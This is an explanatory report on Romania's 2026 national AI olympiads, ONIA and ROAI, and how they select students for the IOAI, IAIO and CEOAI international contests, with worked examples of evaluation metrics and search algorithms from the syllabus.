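# Romania's national AI olympiad of April 2026 and the selection of its international teams

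## What is an AI olympiad, and which international ones does Romania enter?

In April 2026, Romanian high school students competed in the national stage of an artificial intelligence (AI) olympiad. The best joined the national squads, training groups from which Romania picks its teams for contests abroad.

A science olympiad is a contest for school students in a single subject. A country usually runs local and national rounds, trains the strongest students and sends a few of them to an international final. The best-known finals are the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. These finals are meant for each country's best four to six students, and aim to challenge them and draw them towards careers in science, according to IOAI's *About*, a page by the organisers of the largest AI contest. World contests in AI began only in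 2024, according to *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate* (2026) by Agerpres, the Romanian national news agency.

### How an AI contest differs from a programming contest

In a programming olympiad, students write algorithms, or exact step-by-step procedures. Under the rules of IOI 2026, the latest informatics olympiad, they got three tasks a day for two days, with five hours each day to solve them. A typical task might ask for the shortest route through a road network. The student works out a procedure and writes it as a program, which the judges run on test cases that have a correct answer.

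For many useful tasks, such as identifying spam, nobody can write down a complete rule. In an AI olympiad, students therefore write code that derives a rule from examples, and the judges measure how well the rule works on new examples.

Suppose the organisers give each contestant 1,000 messages labelled "spam" or "not spam". The contestant's code uses these training data to fit a model, a program with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the model's answers match the labels as often as possible. A very simple model might keep one number per word, so that "prize" makes it more likely to class a message as spam and "homework" makes it less likely. The model then classifies another 100 messages, the hidden test data, whose correct labels only the organisers have. If 85 of its answers match those labels, its accuracy is 85%. Accuracy is one evaluation metric, a formula for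 calculating a score from a model's predictions.

Keeping the test data secret matters because a model can memorise its training data. It would then score 100% on the old messages and fail on new ones. Students could also keep adjusting a model until it happened to suit the test. To prevent this, IOAI's contest rules (2025) used two separate datasets. Students saw provisional scores on the validation data during the contest and their scores on the test data only afterwards. The rules class any attempt to access the test data as cheating.

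The choice of metric can change who wins. Say that only 10 of the 100 hidden messages are spam. A model that marks every message "not spam" gets 90 right, an accuracy of 90%, though it has caught nothing. A second model flags 12 messages, and 8 of those really are spam. It makes six mistakes, four false alarms and two misses, and reaches 94%. On accuracy the two look close. The F1-score, another metric that the IOAI rules mention, pulls them apart, because it gives no credit for ordinary messages that the model leaves alone:

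F1 = (2 × hits) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The first model scores 0. The second scores 16/22, or about 0.73.

AI tasks also tend to have no perfect solution. A shortest-route problem has a definite answer, but a spam filter can nearly always be improved a little. For that reason, IOAI had no fixed full mark in 2025. It set the top of each task's scale at the best contestant's score or 90% of the score of its committee's near-optimal solution, whichever was higher.

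### The three international contests

Romania enters three international AI olympiads: the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO) and the Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (CEOAI).

| | IOAI | IAIO | CEOAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | Burgas, August 2024 | Riyadh, September 2024 | Cluj-Napoca, July 2026 |
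| Who runs it | LERAI Foundation (Bulgaria) and an international board | IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana, with partners | Babeș-Bolyai University, Romania's education ministry and the Nitro Association (2026) |
| Team | Up to four students; a second team in some years | Up to four students | Four students; the host entered more |
| Contest time | Two days of six hours, plus a team challenge | Two rounds; one test day in 2024 lasted five hours | Two days |
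| Theory and practice | Practical | One theory round, one practical round | Mainly practical; some accounts add theory |
| Ethics | Talks outside the contest | Part of the assessment, by the organisers' account | A theme in the host's plans |

### IOAI

IOAI began in Bulgaria. Its five initiators worked through the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered there in December 2023, according to IOAI's regulations (2025). The first edition, in Burgas in August 2024, drew 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, including Romania. By the end of June 2026, 106 countries and territories had registered for the third edition in Astana, Kazakhstan, according to IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026).

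The member countries formally control the olympiad through its highest body, a General Assembly in which each country has one vote. A board runs the olympiad between assemblies. The foundation, LERAI, still has considerable control. It owns the name and logo, manages the money, has three reserved seats on the board, and may take over entirely if the board stops functioning for three months.

IOAI works with one accredited organisation per country. If two apply, the board asks them to reach an agreement and chooses between them if they can't. The competitions that select a country's team must be non-profit and open to students from the whole country. They can be in AI, informatics, mathematics, linguistics or a related field.

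A team has up to four students and a leader. Contestants must be 20 or younger on 1 July of the contest year and must still have been in school or home-schooled the previous December. Each year the board decides whether countries may send a second team. Romania evidently had two teams in Astana, since *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports a delegation of eight students.

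Only the individual contest counts towards medals. IOAI's *Schedule* for Astana set it for 4 and 6 August, from 09:00 to 15:00 on both days. Under the 2025 rules, the first day had three tasks that built on problems the teams had received about a month earlier, so preparing at home helped. The second day had two or three tasks that nobody had seen. Students wrote code, fitted models to training data and ran them on test data, with no separate theory paper.

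IOAI also has a team challenge, whose style changes every year. In 2024 teams used existing AI tools to design an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. The plan for 2026 was much more technical, with all teams spending an afternoon programming robots in simulation and the ten best moving on to real machines. A third contest, GAITE (Global AI Talent Empowerment), offers easier tasks and hints to countries new to the olympiad, so Romania is not eligible. All three remain in IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026. IOAI (2026) also opened a separate track, with its own six-hour windows, in which organisations could enter AI models on the individual tasks.

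Contestants are not marked on ethics, but they swear an oath to compete honestly and to work with AI ethically. The Astana schedule also included a 90-minute session on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, on the free day between the two contests.

### IAIO

IAIO is a different body with nearly the same name. It held its first edition in Riyadh from 8 to 12 September 2024. Although this was a month after Burgas, Saudi Gazette still described it as the first of its kind in *Saudi Arabia to host first international AI Olympiad in Riyadh* (2024). The Saudi government's data and AI authority hosted the event, and two research centres under UNESCO's auspices, one Saudi and one Slovenian, organised it. IRCAI (2024), the Slovenian centre, reported 90 students from 25 countries.

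IRCAI, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, has since taken the lead on IAIO. Its director, John Shawe-Taylor, is also IAIO's president. The centre announced the second edition for 2025 but held it in Ljubljana from 23 to 27 February 2026 with ACM Slovenia, a computing society. IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026) put attendance at 98 students from 24 countries. IOAI lists more than four times as many countries. Vietnam will host the next IAIO in 2027.

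IAIO's theory round sets it apart. In Riyadh, students came in teams of up to four but competed individually over two days, with scientific questions on the first and practical problems on the second. One day of tests lasted five hours, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Scientific Testing Continues for First International AI Olympiad in Riyadh*. The Ljubljana olympiad also had scientific and practical parts. Its Scientific Round had questions in mathematics, logic, physics and data science. In the Practical Round, students programmed solutions to sustainability problems on Zindi, an online platform for data science competitions.

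IAIO's organisers also emphasise ethics more than IOAI's do, though it is hard to tell how much it counts. In 2024 IRCAI wrote that students were evaluated on ethical issues as well as technical knowledge, and the social impact of AI was one of ten topics in the preparatory lectures. After Ljubljana the centre made the weaker claim that it had "encouraged" participants to build fair and accountable solutions. The University of Bucharest's *Outstanding results for Romania at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO)* makes a stronger claim, mentioning problems with "complex ethical dilemmas" and calling IAIO the only international AI olympiad to test both theory and practice systematically. The university is not a neutral judge, since its staff accompanied the Romanian team of four, but the point about theory looks fair when compared with IOAI's rules.

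### CEOAI

Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, hosted the first CEOAI, the newest of the three olympiads, from 14 to 19 July 2026. The organisers announced it in IOAI's *Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a joint project with the education ministry and the Nitro Association, which also helps to run Romania's selection. It is modelled on a programming contest, the Central European Olympiad in Informatics. According to CEOI 2024's *About the Central-European Olympiad in Informatics*, that contest began in 1994 and takes four students per country.

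CEOAI adopted the same team size. *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)*, a short Slovak-language notice by RKB, describes a delegation as four contestants and two leaders, and adds that some of the students took part only online. Romania, the host, had a larger group, since it won eight medals, according to Dumitrescu (2026) in *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad*, which implies at least eight students.

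Accounts of CEOAI's format differ. The IOAI announcement described two days of practical challenges on the IOAI pattern, while Agerpres, working from a university press release, reported theoretical and practical tests. The host faculty's plans, in Babeș-Bolyai University's *Central-European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, added thematic work on health, the environment, education and ethics, without making clear whether any of it would be scored. The Ukrainian olympiad site's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (uoi.ua, 2026) says the contest follows "IAIO standards". That may be a slip for IOAI, because IOAI's *Regional Olympiads in Artificial Intelligence 2026* lists CEOAI among its five affiliated regional contests, which are supposed to follow the IOAI syllabus and serve as training for the August final. But CEOAI also has links to IAIO. Shawe-Taylor was a guest at the opening, and Romania planned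 to pick its teams for CEOAI and the next IAIO through the same national contest, ROAI.

### Names that are easy to confuse

IOAI and IAIO are easy to confuse because their acronyms use the same letters and both have links to UNESCO, which is patron of IOAI 2026 and under whose auspices IAIO's main organiser works. News reports often merge the two, as Agerpres did when it gave a single total for Romania's medals at "the two International Olympiads". Participating countries treat them as separate events. On the Macedonian IAIO site, for example, the organisers of North Macedonia's selection for IAIO list IOAI and CEOAI under "Other AI Olympiads". The safest way to tell the two apart is by host city, since Burgas and Astana are IOAI hosts, while Riyadh and Ljubljana are IAIO hosts.

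CEOAI, by contrast, is one contest with several names. It appears as EUROAI in the Slovak notice, while the Romanian press calls it the European olympiad, as in Mărăcine's (2026) interview with a gold medallist, *În loc să ne temem de AI, mai bine să găsim modalități*. The broader name is arguably more accurate, since the contest takes teams from all over Europe and guests from outside it.

In Romania, ROAI is the name of a national contest, but in IOAI's regulations it stands for any Regional Olympiad in AI, such as CEOAI.

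## What took place in April 2026, and are ROAI and ONIA the same olympiad?

Romania almost certainly had two national AI olympiads in 2026. ONIA (Olimpiada Națională de Inteligență Artificială) held its final in Bucharest from 17 to 20 April and qualified students for IOAI. ROAI, which the Nitro Association helps run, qualified students for CEOAI and the next IAIO. In 2025, both names referred to the same contest.

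### The ONIA final at Politehnica

The ONIA final took place at the National University of Science and Technology Politehnica Bucharest. The main account of it comes from a co-organiser, the Romanian Hub for Artificial Intelligence (HRIA). Politehnica leads HRIA, a research project whose director, Adina Florea, also chairs ONIA's scientific committee.

The finalists were the high school students with the best results in the county round. The organisers ranked each grade separately, so students competed for medals only within their own year. The education ministry awarded the medals and official prizes. The top students then moved on to the national squads, aiming for a place at IOAI.

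HRIA did not name the winners or give attendance in its account. The outcome became visible only in August, when eight students competed for Romania at IOAI in Astana. According to Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the team had support from the ministry, HRIA and UPIR (the union of Romania's computer science teachers). The team's two coordinators came from Politehnica and the West University of Timișoara, another HRIA partner.

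### Did the ROAI final go ahead?

The University of Bucharest described ROAI's plans shortly after the Ljubljana IAIO in February. The local round had just ended, on 15 February. A county round in partner centres would follow, then a national stage at Genesis College, a school in Bucharest. The best students would go on to a training camp at another Bucharest school, the Tudor Vianu National College of Computer Science. The organisers would then choose the international teams.

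The contest took place. Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a July press release, reports that Romania's CEOAI squad came through the ROAI stages, and names Genesis College and Tudor Vianu as partners in organising them. The plan named the same two schools, so the final probably took place at Genesis College. It must have fallen between the end of the local round in mid-February and the start of CEOAI on 14 July, but no firm evidence places it in April.

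Fodor (2025), in *Romania's Cluj to host first edition of Central European Olympiad*, wrote that the "national phase" of CEOAI would take place "this April" at the West University of Timișoara, which was not the venue of either final. The organisers may have changed their plans, or Fodor may have mixed up the two contests.

### How many students took part?

Reported figures for the national stage range from 120 to 160 students, but it is unclear whether they refer to the ONIA final, the ROAI final or neither. At least two numbers in or near that range are from other events.

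The first is "over 150", the attendance at the national final of May 2025, from IOAI's *Romania’s National AI Olympiad (ROAI 2025) Kicks Off with Government-Backed Edition* (2025). That article uses both ROAI and ONIA for a single contest, so a reader could easily mistakenly apply the figure to either of the 2026 finals.

The second figure, "over 120", appears in *Elevii români, medaliați la Olimpiada Internațională de Inteligență Artificială de Iarnă*, an article in the education newspaper Tribuna Învățământului. It refers to the international contest in Ljubljana, and it looks too high even for that. The newspaper reported more than 120 students from 38 countries, while the University of Bucharest reported 95 from 25, which is close to the organisers' total.

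The number of students at each 2026 final is therefore still unclear. Adding the figures together or treating them as two estimates of the same group would be a mistake.

### One contest with two names in 2025

Romania was selecting students for AI olympiads before it had an official one of its own. It had a team at the first IOAI in Burgas in 2024, and the news digest Informat.ro mentions Romanian distinctions at international AI contests that year. It is unclear how the organisers chose those first students. Former IOAI contestants, evidently including some of them, recorded the introductory video lessons for the 2025 county round.

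The ministry's involvement began in 2025. IOAI calls that year's contest the "first government-supported edition", which suggests there was at least one earlier edition without government support. The county round took place on 29 April and the final on 16–19 May, at the University of Bucharest's Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. The final consisted of one five-hour competition and workshops led by the university's doctoral students and teaching assistants.

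The article uses "ROAI 2025" in its headline and mostly "ONIA" in its text, but both names referred to the same event, with the same students and the same final. The names probably differ because of language. ONIA abbreviates the Romanian for "National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", while ROAI works as an English label and follows the pattern of IOAI.

The groups that appear separately in 2026 also worked together on the 2025 contest:

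- The University of Bucharest hosted the final.
- HRIA was a co-organiser and had members on the scientific committee, according to HRIA's *Romanian National Artificial Intelligence Olympiad 2025* (2025).
- All rounds ran on Nitro AI Judge, the Nitro Association's online platform for submitting and scoring solutions.
- The ministry gave its backing.

This one contest supplied teams for two international olympiads, IOAI in Beijing in August 2025 and IAIO in Ljubljana the following February. The four students on the Ljubljana team also went through a final selection stage, which Politehnica hosted in partnership with Nitro, as Tribuna Învățământului reported. Politehnica was later the venue of ONIA.

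### What changed for 2025–26

By the next school year, the path to the international contests had forked.

| | ONIA 2026 | ROAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | County | Local |
| National final | Politehnica Bucharest, 17–20 April | Planned for Genesis College, Bucharest; date unconfirmed |
| Organisers and backers | HRIA, the education ministry and technical universities | Genesis College, Tudor Vianu, the Nitro Association and three universities |
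| Awards | Ministry medals, with a ranking for each grade | Unconfirmed |
| International contests | IOAI | CEOAI 2026 and IAIO 2027 |

The three universities behind ROAI are Babeș-Bolyai in Cluj-Napoca, the University of Bucharest and Alexandru Ioan Cuza University in Iași. The last two also supplied the coordinators of the CEOAI squad. UPIR is not in the table because its known role is supporting the IOAI team. It may also have helped with the ONIA final, but that is unconfirmed.

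ROAI and ONIA are probably now different competitions, because their venues, first rounds and international destinations all differ. No organiser states this outright. The closest statement is a line in Agerpres' press release that "several" national AI olympiads in Romania use Nitro AI Judge, which could refer to successive years of one olympiad.

The teams fit this reading. Eight Romanians won medals at CEOAI in July and eight at IOAI in August, but only Darius-Adrian Dobre from Râmnicu Vâlcea and Iulian Nistor from Cluj-Napoca won medals at both. One ranking could have produced both teams if the organisers had deliberately spread the places among more students, but two selections open to the same students are a simpler explanation.

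The institutions behind ROAI and ONIA overlap, however. The University of Bucharest and Babeș-Bolyai University support ROAI and are also partners in HRIA, which co-organises ONIA. HRIA brings together seven universities and eight small technology companies, so a university can belong to it without having any part in ONIA.

The *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială* (2025), a proposed syllabus, uses a third name, "Academic Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", and could belong to either competition. It is an annex to the olympiad's rules from 2025–26 onwards. The ministry requires official olympiads to have specific rules with annexes, which points to ONIA. But the syllabus starts with a local round, as ROAI did, whereas HRIA describes ONIA as starting at county level. It also advises students to practise on Nitro's platform and watch the recorded lessons on Nitro's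 video channel. The document may well date from before the two competitions took their final shape.

### What makes an olympiad official

In Romania, "school olympiad" is a legal category. The current rules are in order 6727/2025, Ministerul Educației și Cercetării's *Ordin pentru aprobarea Normelor metodologice privind organizarea și desfășurarea olimpiadelor școlare* (2025). The education minister, Daniel David, signed it on 25 November 2025, partway through the 2025–26 school year, and it replaced rules from 2012.

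An olympiad has to test one or more subjects from the national curriculum, though it may also cover fields "such as" linguistics, statistics or astronomy. The order does not name AI, but the wording leaves room for it. The other main requirements are:

- **Reach.** A national olympiad normally has contestants from every county and every sector of Bucharest. A competition that reaches at least half of them can be a national "school contest", which is a separate category.
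- **Approval.** School inspectorates, universities and other institutions can propose competitions. A national commission at the ministry evaluates most of them, and the minister approves a new list by order each school year.
- **Rules and tasks.** The commission drafts each national olympiad's specific rules, which a state secretary has to approve. It also arranges for the tasks and marking schemes of the county round, through the National Centre for Curriculum and Evaluation.
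- **Cost.** Students and teachers pay nothing to take part, and the organisers may not make them buy books or equipment. The ministry can approve a competition without funding it.

The order also allows inspectorates to skip the school and local rounds when few students or schools can take part. An official olympiad in a new field could therefore start at county level, as ONIA did.

The ministry's list can include only one national olympiad for each school subject, vocational qualification or training field, so ONIA and ROAI could not both be on it if the ministry counted AI as a subject or field. The limit might not apply if the ministry classed them as multidisciplinary. The ministry's medals at Politehnica strongly suggest that ONIA had the official place in 2026, but only the approved 2026 list could confirm it.

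The classification matters for the size of the final as well. In a single-subject olympiad, each of Romania's 41 counties and Bucharest's six sectors gets one place per grade. With four high school grades, that makes:

(41 + 6) × 4 = 188 places

The ministry then funds extra places for the students with the next-best scores in the country: 43 per grade in mathematics, informatics, physics, chemistry and biology, and 23 per grade in other subjects. At the lower rate, an AI final would have up to 280 contestants. A multidisciplinary olympiad starts with far fewer, because each county or sector gets two places for the whole competition, or 94 before any additions. A final of 120 to 160 students would be possible under either system, since some counties may not fill their places, so attendance cannot be determined from the order.

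The ministry keeps a separate list of international competitions for which students qualify through a national stage. World contests are in the first category, and European or regional ones are in the second. The national commission prepares the paperwork for the ministerial orders under which Romania's official teams travel.

### Has either side explained the split?

Neither side's account of its own olympiad explains why there are two. HRIA's report on the April final does not mention ROAI, and the University of Bucharest's announcement of the ROAI rounds does not mention ONIA. IOAI accredits only one organisation per country, so the two olympiads could not each have sent a team there independently. That is a consequence of having two competitions, and no organiser has given it as the reason for them.

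The ministry intervened once in a way that affected the ROAI team. It was one of CEOAI's organisers, and Babeș-Bolyai University had announced that Romania would choose its team on Nitro's platform, in what IOAI called the "ROAI" selection. Yet the ministry decided that the Romanians should compete as a guest delegation, a status IOAI had described in its announcement as being for countries outside Europe. According to Agerpres' release, the organisers then adjusted the official ranking, in which a Romanian student had come third.

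It is unclear why the ministry did this. Dumitrescu cites the ministry as the source for Romania's eight medals, so the ministry did not disown the team.

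## How does a student get from a local round to the international team?

A Romanian student must get through several rounds of tests to reach an international AI olympiad. In 2025, about 2% of the students who sat the county round won a place at IOAI. In 2026 there were two routes. ONIA led to IOAI and to an official team for CEOAI. ROAI led to a second CEOAI team and will supply the team for the next IAIO.

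### The 2025 selection, stage by stage

The 2025 contest is the best worked example, because ROAI and ONIA were still one olympiad and IOAI gave figures for nearly every stage.

| Stage | Date in 2025 | Students | Share who advanced from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| County round | 29 April | Over 400 | First stage |
| National final | 16–19 May | About 150 | About 38% |
| Training camp with selection exams | 17–24 June | Unknown | Unknown |
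| Team for IOAI in Beijing | August | 8 | About 5% of finalists |

The county round was the first qualifier, so students did not need an earlier result to enter. It eliminated the most students, about 250, but finalists had a much lower chance of advancing, and only about one in 19 reached Beijing.

After the five-hour final, the remaining students sat three more five-hour exams at the camp, on language processing, computer vision and AI theory. Those exams totaled 15 hours, so one bad day hurt a student's chances less than it would have in May. Professors from several parts of the country also taught advanced topics at the camp, which probably helped students who learned quickly as well as those who arrived well prepared.

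IOAI describes the eight as the top students after the three exams. This suggests that everyone started the camp with equal scores, although the organisers may have added points from the final. The main missing figure is the number of students at the camp. If 16 attended, half of them made the team, but if 40 attended, only one in five did.

### Why the IAIO team came from the previous year's olympiad

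The four Romanians who competed at IAIO in Ljubljana in February 2026 had qualified through the 2025 olympiad. Tribuna Învățământului mentions a last selection stage at Politehnica, which may have been the June camp or a separate exam later in the year.

The contest took place nine months after the national final in May, partly because IRCAI had announced this IAIO for 2025 but held it in February 2026. Romania's next selection could not have produced a team in time, because ROAI's local round ended on 15 February, eight days before the contest opened in Ljubljana.

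Because of the long delay, a student who took up AI in the autumn of 2025 could not join the Ljubljana team, however good they were by February. A finalist in grade 12, the last year of high school, would normally have left school before the delay ended.

Counting the four IAIO places slightly improves the 2025 odds. If none of those four students was also on the Beijing team, 12 of roughly 400 students went abroad, or 3%.

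Students who entered ROAI's local round in January 2026 were competing for places at the next IAIO, to be held in Vietnam in 2027. Their wait will be similar, at least 11 months.

### The ONIA route in 2026

HRIA describes ONIA as having a county stage, a national stage and a team selection stage. The olympiad's specific rules would settle details such as tie-breaks. The outline probably came from order 6727/2025 of Romania's Ministry of Education and Research, if ONIA was the ministry's official AI olympiad.

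Under that order, students from state, private and religious schools may all enter. If an olympiad has a separate contest for each grade, students may enter the contest for a higher grade but not a lower one. To reach the national final, they need at least 60 points in the county round and either the county's place for their grade or one of the additional places from the national ranking.

If the ministry treated AI as a single subject at the lower rate, each grade had 47 county places and 23 additional ones, so about two thirds of the places depended on where a student lived.

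For example, a grade 11 student who scores 82 points but comes second in a strong county would qualify only by being among the best 23 in the country who did not win their county. A student who scores 63 and wins a county where few people entered would qualify at once.

Competition for many county places was probably light. A county round the size of the one in 2025 would have only about two candidates for each of the 188 county places:

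400 / 188 ≈ 2.1

In a small county, reaching the 60-point minimum could easily have been harder than beating the other contestants. If nobody reaches it, the county's place can go into the national pool. Under the specific rules, up to half of the additional places for a grade that does not fill them can also move to another grade. A final could therefore have many more older students than younger ones.

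A multidisciplinary olympiad gets only 12 additional places, for a total of 106, and needs a state secretary's approval to exceed that. Only a single-subject olympiad could therefore hold a final of 120 to 160 students without such approval.

After the ONIA final, the top students moved on to the national squads. The size of these squads and the dates of their exams are unknown. The final ended on 20 April, about 12 weeks before CEOAI began on 14 July and nearly 15 weeks before IOAI began on 2 August.

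### The ROAI route in 2026

ROAI began with a local round from 31 January to 15 February, for which 534 people registered, according to the University of Bucharest. The county stage, the national stage and the camp at Tudor Vianu were to follow, and the organisers would then pick the teams for CEOAI and IAIO.

The local round was probably online, because it lasted 16 days and only the county stage had designated centres. The proposed syllabus, *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială*, also allows students unrestricted internet access in the local round. It is unclear whether ROAI adopted that rule or how many students advanced from each stage.

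Eight students reached CEOAI through ROAI, which is 1.5% of the 534 registrations. This rate is not directly comparable with the 2% for IOAI in 2025, because the 2025 figure is based on students who sat the county round, whereas some of the people who registered for ROAI may never have submitted a solution.

Students with good results from earlier years still had to go through the new selection. Ștefan Asandei, who won gold at the 2025 national olympiad, was on the ROAI team for CEOAI, and Agerpres reports that the team qualified through the ROAI stages.

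Squad sizes are hard to establish because the Romanian word "lot" can mean either the larger group that trains together or the few students who finally travel. Agerpres uses "lotul național" for the eight who competed in Cluj-Napoca, so the phrase does not show how many attended the camp.

The syllabus more clearly separates the national squad from the teams that represent Romania, with one set of selection exams for the squad and another, covering extra topics, for the teams. A student could do well in the final, win a place in the squad and still have to go through another selection. The syllabus may belong to either olympiad, and neither ROAI nor ONIA has confirmed following this plan in 2026.

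### Two Romanian teams at CEOAI

Romania had two teams in Cluj-Napoca. Besides the eight students from ROAI, Răzvan Matei Dedu, Luca Ștefan Nicolae and David Gheorghica Istrate won medals for what the ministry called the Romanian team (Mocanu, 2026, *România a obținut trei medalii la prima ediție a Olimpiadei Central-Europene*). According to the ministry, they came through the official preparation and selection of the national squads, which used the ONIA results.

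This probably explains why the ministry made the ROAI students a guest delegation. CEOAI's standard delegation has four contestants, and the ministry had its own team to fill those places. The arrangement was a change from the plan IOAI had announced in December 2025, which was to use ROAI alone.

The two teams also make it very hard to argue that ROAI and ONIA were one olympiad in 2026. The routes to the international contests were as follows:

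| International contest | National selection | Romanian students |
|---|---|---|
| IOAI, Beijing, August 2025 | The single 2025 olympiad | 8 |
| IAIO, Ljubljana, February 2026 | The single 2025 olympiad | 4 |
| CEOAI, Cluj-Napoca, July 2026: official team | ONIA 2026 | At least 3 |
| CEOAI, Cluj-Napoca, July 2026: guest delegation | ROAI 2026 | 8 |
| IOAI, Astana, August 2026 | ONIA 2026 | 8 |
| IAIO, Vietnam, 2027 | ROAI 2026, as planned | Up to 4 |

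None of the three medallists from the official CEOAI team went to IOAI in Astana. The organisers may have sent their best eight students to IOAI and the next few to CEOAI, or they may have deliberately spread the places among more students.

### Can one student follow both routes?

Darius-Adrian Dobre and Iulian Nistor were the two students who won medals at both CEOAI and IOAI, evidently in 2026. They were on the ROAI team in Cluj-Napoca, and ONIA was the route to the team for Astana.

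The dates allowed a student to compete in both, since CEOAI ended on 19 July and IOAI began on 2 August. The work before the summer was harder to combine, because a student on both routes had two sets of rounds and possibly two camps during the school year.

The other six students in the ROAI team did not go to Astana, judging by the medallist lists that Dumitrescu and Bursa published. They may have entered ONIA and not made the team, or they may not have entered. Comparing the teams therefore doesn't show which selection was harder.

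Together, the two routes gave at least 17 different students a place at an international contest in summer 2026, compared with the eight who went to IOAI in summer 2025. There were more places partly because the contest in Cluj-Napoca was new and partly because Romania, as host, entered two teams there.

### What does ranking by grade do to the team?

ONIA ranked students within their own grade, but places on the international teams are not tied to a grade. The three known members of the official CEOAI team were in grades 10, 11 and 12, so the organisers had to compare students from separate rankings at some point.

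They could do this in two ways. They could take the best few students from each grade into the squad, or they could take the highest scores regardless of grade. Suppose a final produced these scores, all on the same tasks:

| Grade | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 74 | 61 | 58 |
| 10 | 79 | 70 | 66 |
| 11 | 88 | 83 | 77 |
| 12 | 92 | 89 | 85 |

If the squad takes two students from each grade, the grade 9 student with 61 points gets in and the grade 12 student with 85 does not. If it takes the eight best scores, the top three students in each of grades 11 and 12 qualify, along with only the top student in grade 10, with 79, and in grade 9, with 74.

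 Six of the eight places then go to the two oldest grades, compared with four under the first method.

There is a good argument for taking students from each grade. A 14- or 15-year-old has had less time to learn mathematics and programming, and may have three more years to compete, so a place at the camp is partly preparation for a later team. The disadvantage is to older students who miss the camp, since only squad members can win a place in the team.

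This matters more if the camp squad is small. An older student who just misses a squad of 30 would have been unlikely to finish in the top eight anyway, but a squad of 12 could leave out someone who belonged in the team. HRIA reports that the "top participants" advanced, which fits either method.

Scores from the final may not be comparable across grades. The proposed syllabus has a longer list of topics for grades 11 and 12 than for grades 9 and 10. If the two groups sit different papers, 80 points on one is not equivalent to 80 on the other. A common selection exam solves this by giving everyone in the squad the same tasks.

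Younger students also lose the protection they had in earlier rounds, because under the syllabus the squad exams cover the material for all four grades. A grade 9 gold medallist would have to learn the older students' topics, such as reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), in the weeks after the final.

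## What do the students have to know?

Contestants need Python, some mathematics and a working knowledge of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive rules from data. The most detailed guide is the proposed syllabus for 2025–26, *Programa pentru Olimpiada Academică de Inteligență Artificială*, which the education news site Edupedu published. The syllabus begins with material from a first university course in AI and reaches neural networks by the national final. Romanian schools taught very little of this to the students who competed in April 2026.

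### Which olympiad does the syllabus belong to?

The syllabus could belong to either ONIA or ROAI. Its legal form suggests ONIA, but its local round and links to Nitro's training material fit ROAI slightly better.

The syllabus groups the grades in pairs, whereas ONIA ranked each grade separately. This difference doesn't settle the matter either, because two grades could take the same paper and still be ranked separately.

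Most likely, the drafters were continuing the 2025 olympiad and had not yet planned for two olympiads. They refer students to recordings of squad lessons from "previous editions". Neither olympiad has confirmed adopting the text as drafted, so it is a better guide to what organisers thought students should learn than to what was in the April papers. HRIA (2026) describes the ONIA tasks only in general terms, as combining theory with practice and requiring students to build solutions with modern machine learning tools.

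### How the material grows

Each round includes everything from the rounds before it.

| Round | All grades | Added for grades 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Python; data cleaning; search; regression, naive Bayes, decision trees, support vector machines | Nothing |
| County | Heuristics for A*; ensembles; clustering; simple text and image processing | Dimensionality reduction |
| National | Word vectors; image augmentation; neural networks; pretrained models | Reinforcement learning |
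| Exams for the squad | The full list for grades 9–12 | Nothing |
| Exams for the teams | Extra topics, not named | Nothing |

Older students have only a few extra topics to learn. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the step between the county and national rounds, where a 15-year-old has to go from counting words to training neural networks.

### The local round: cleaning data and searching

Students first need ordinary Python: loops, lists, functions and classes, and reading text files, tables and images. They then learn to repair data, for example by filling a blank in a column with the ages 14, 15 and 16 with their mean, 15. Scaling puts columns with different units on a common range. If incomes range from 2,000 to 6,000 lei, an income of 3,000 becomes (3,000 − 2,000) / (6,000 − 2,000) = 0.25. Without scaling, a method that compares people by distance would depend on income and hardly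 at all on age.

The local round also covers the basic methods of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the spam filter did. Linear regression predicts a number, and logistic regression predicts a probability. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each word or measurement as if each were independent of the others, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

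Search is an older part of AI and uses no training data. The program explores possible moves or states until it finds a good one. In a two-player game, the minimax algorithm assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible. Suppose the possible replies to move X leave you with 3 or 9 points, and those to move Y leave you with 5 or 6. Minimax picks Y because it guarantees at least 5 points, while X guarantees only 3.

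A* (pronounced "A star") finds the cheapest route through a network. For each place n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h is an estimate, or heuristic, of the cost still to come. The program always continues from the place with the lowest f.

An example map has these roads, in kilometres: Start–A 1, Start–B 4, Start–C 2, A–B 2, A–Goal 6 and B–Goal 3. Here h is the straight-line distance to Goal, which is 4 from A, 2 from B and 7 from C.

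| Step | Continue from | Places waiting, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | A: 1 + 4 = 5; B: 4 + 2 = 6; C: 2 + 7 = 9 |
| 2 | A | B: 3 + 2 = 5; Goal: 7 + 0 = 7; C: 9 |
| 3 | B | Goal: 6 + 0 = 6; C: 9 |
| 4 | Goal | Finished: Start–A–B–Goal, 6 km |

In step 2, the program finds a shorter way to B, through A, and replaces B's old value of g. It also finds its first route to Goal, which is 7 km long, but does not stop, because B still has a lower f and might lead to a shorter route, as it turns out to do.

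The program never explores C, which lies in the wrong direction. If h is 0 everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores places in order of distance from the start and would have explored C before B.

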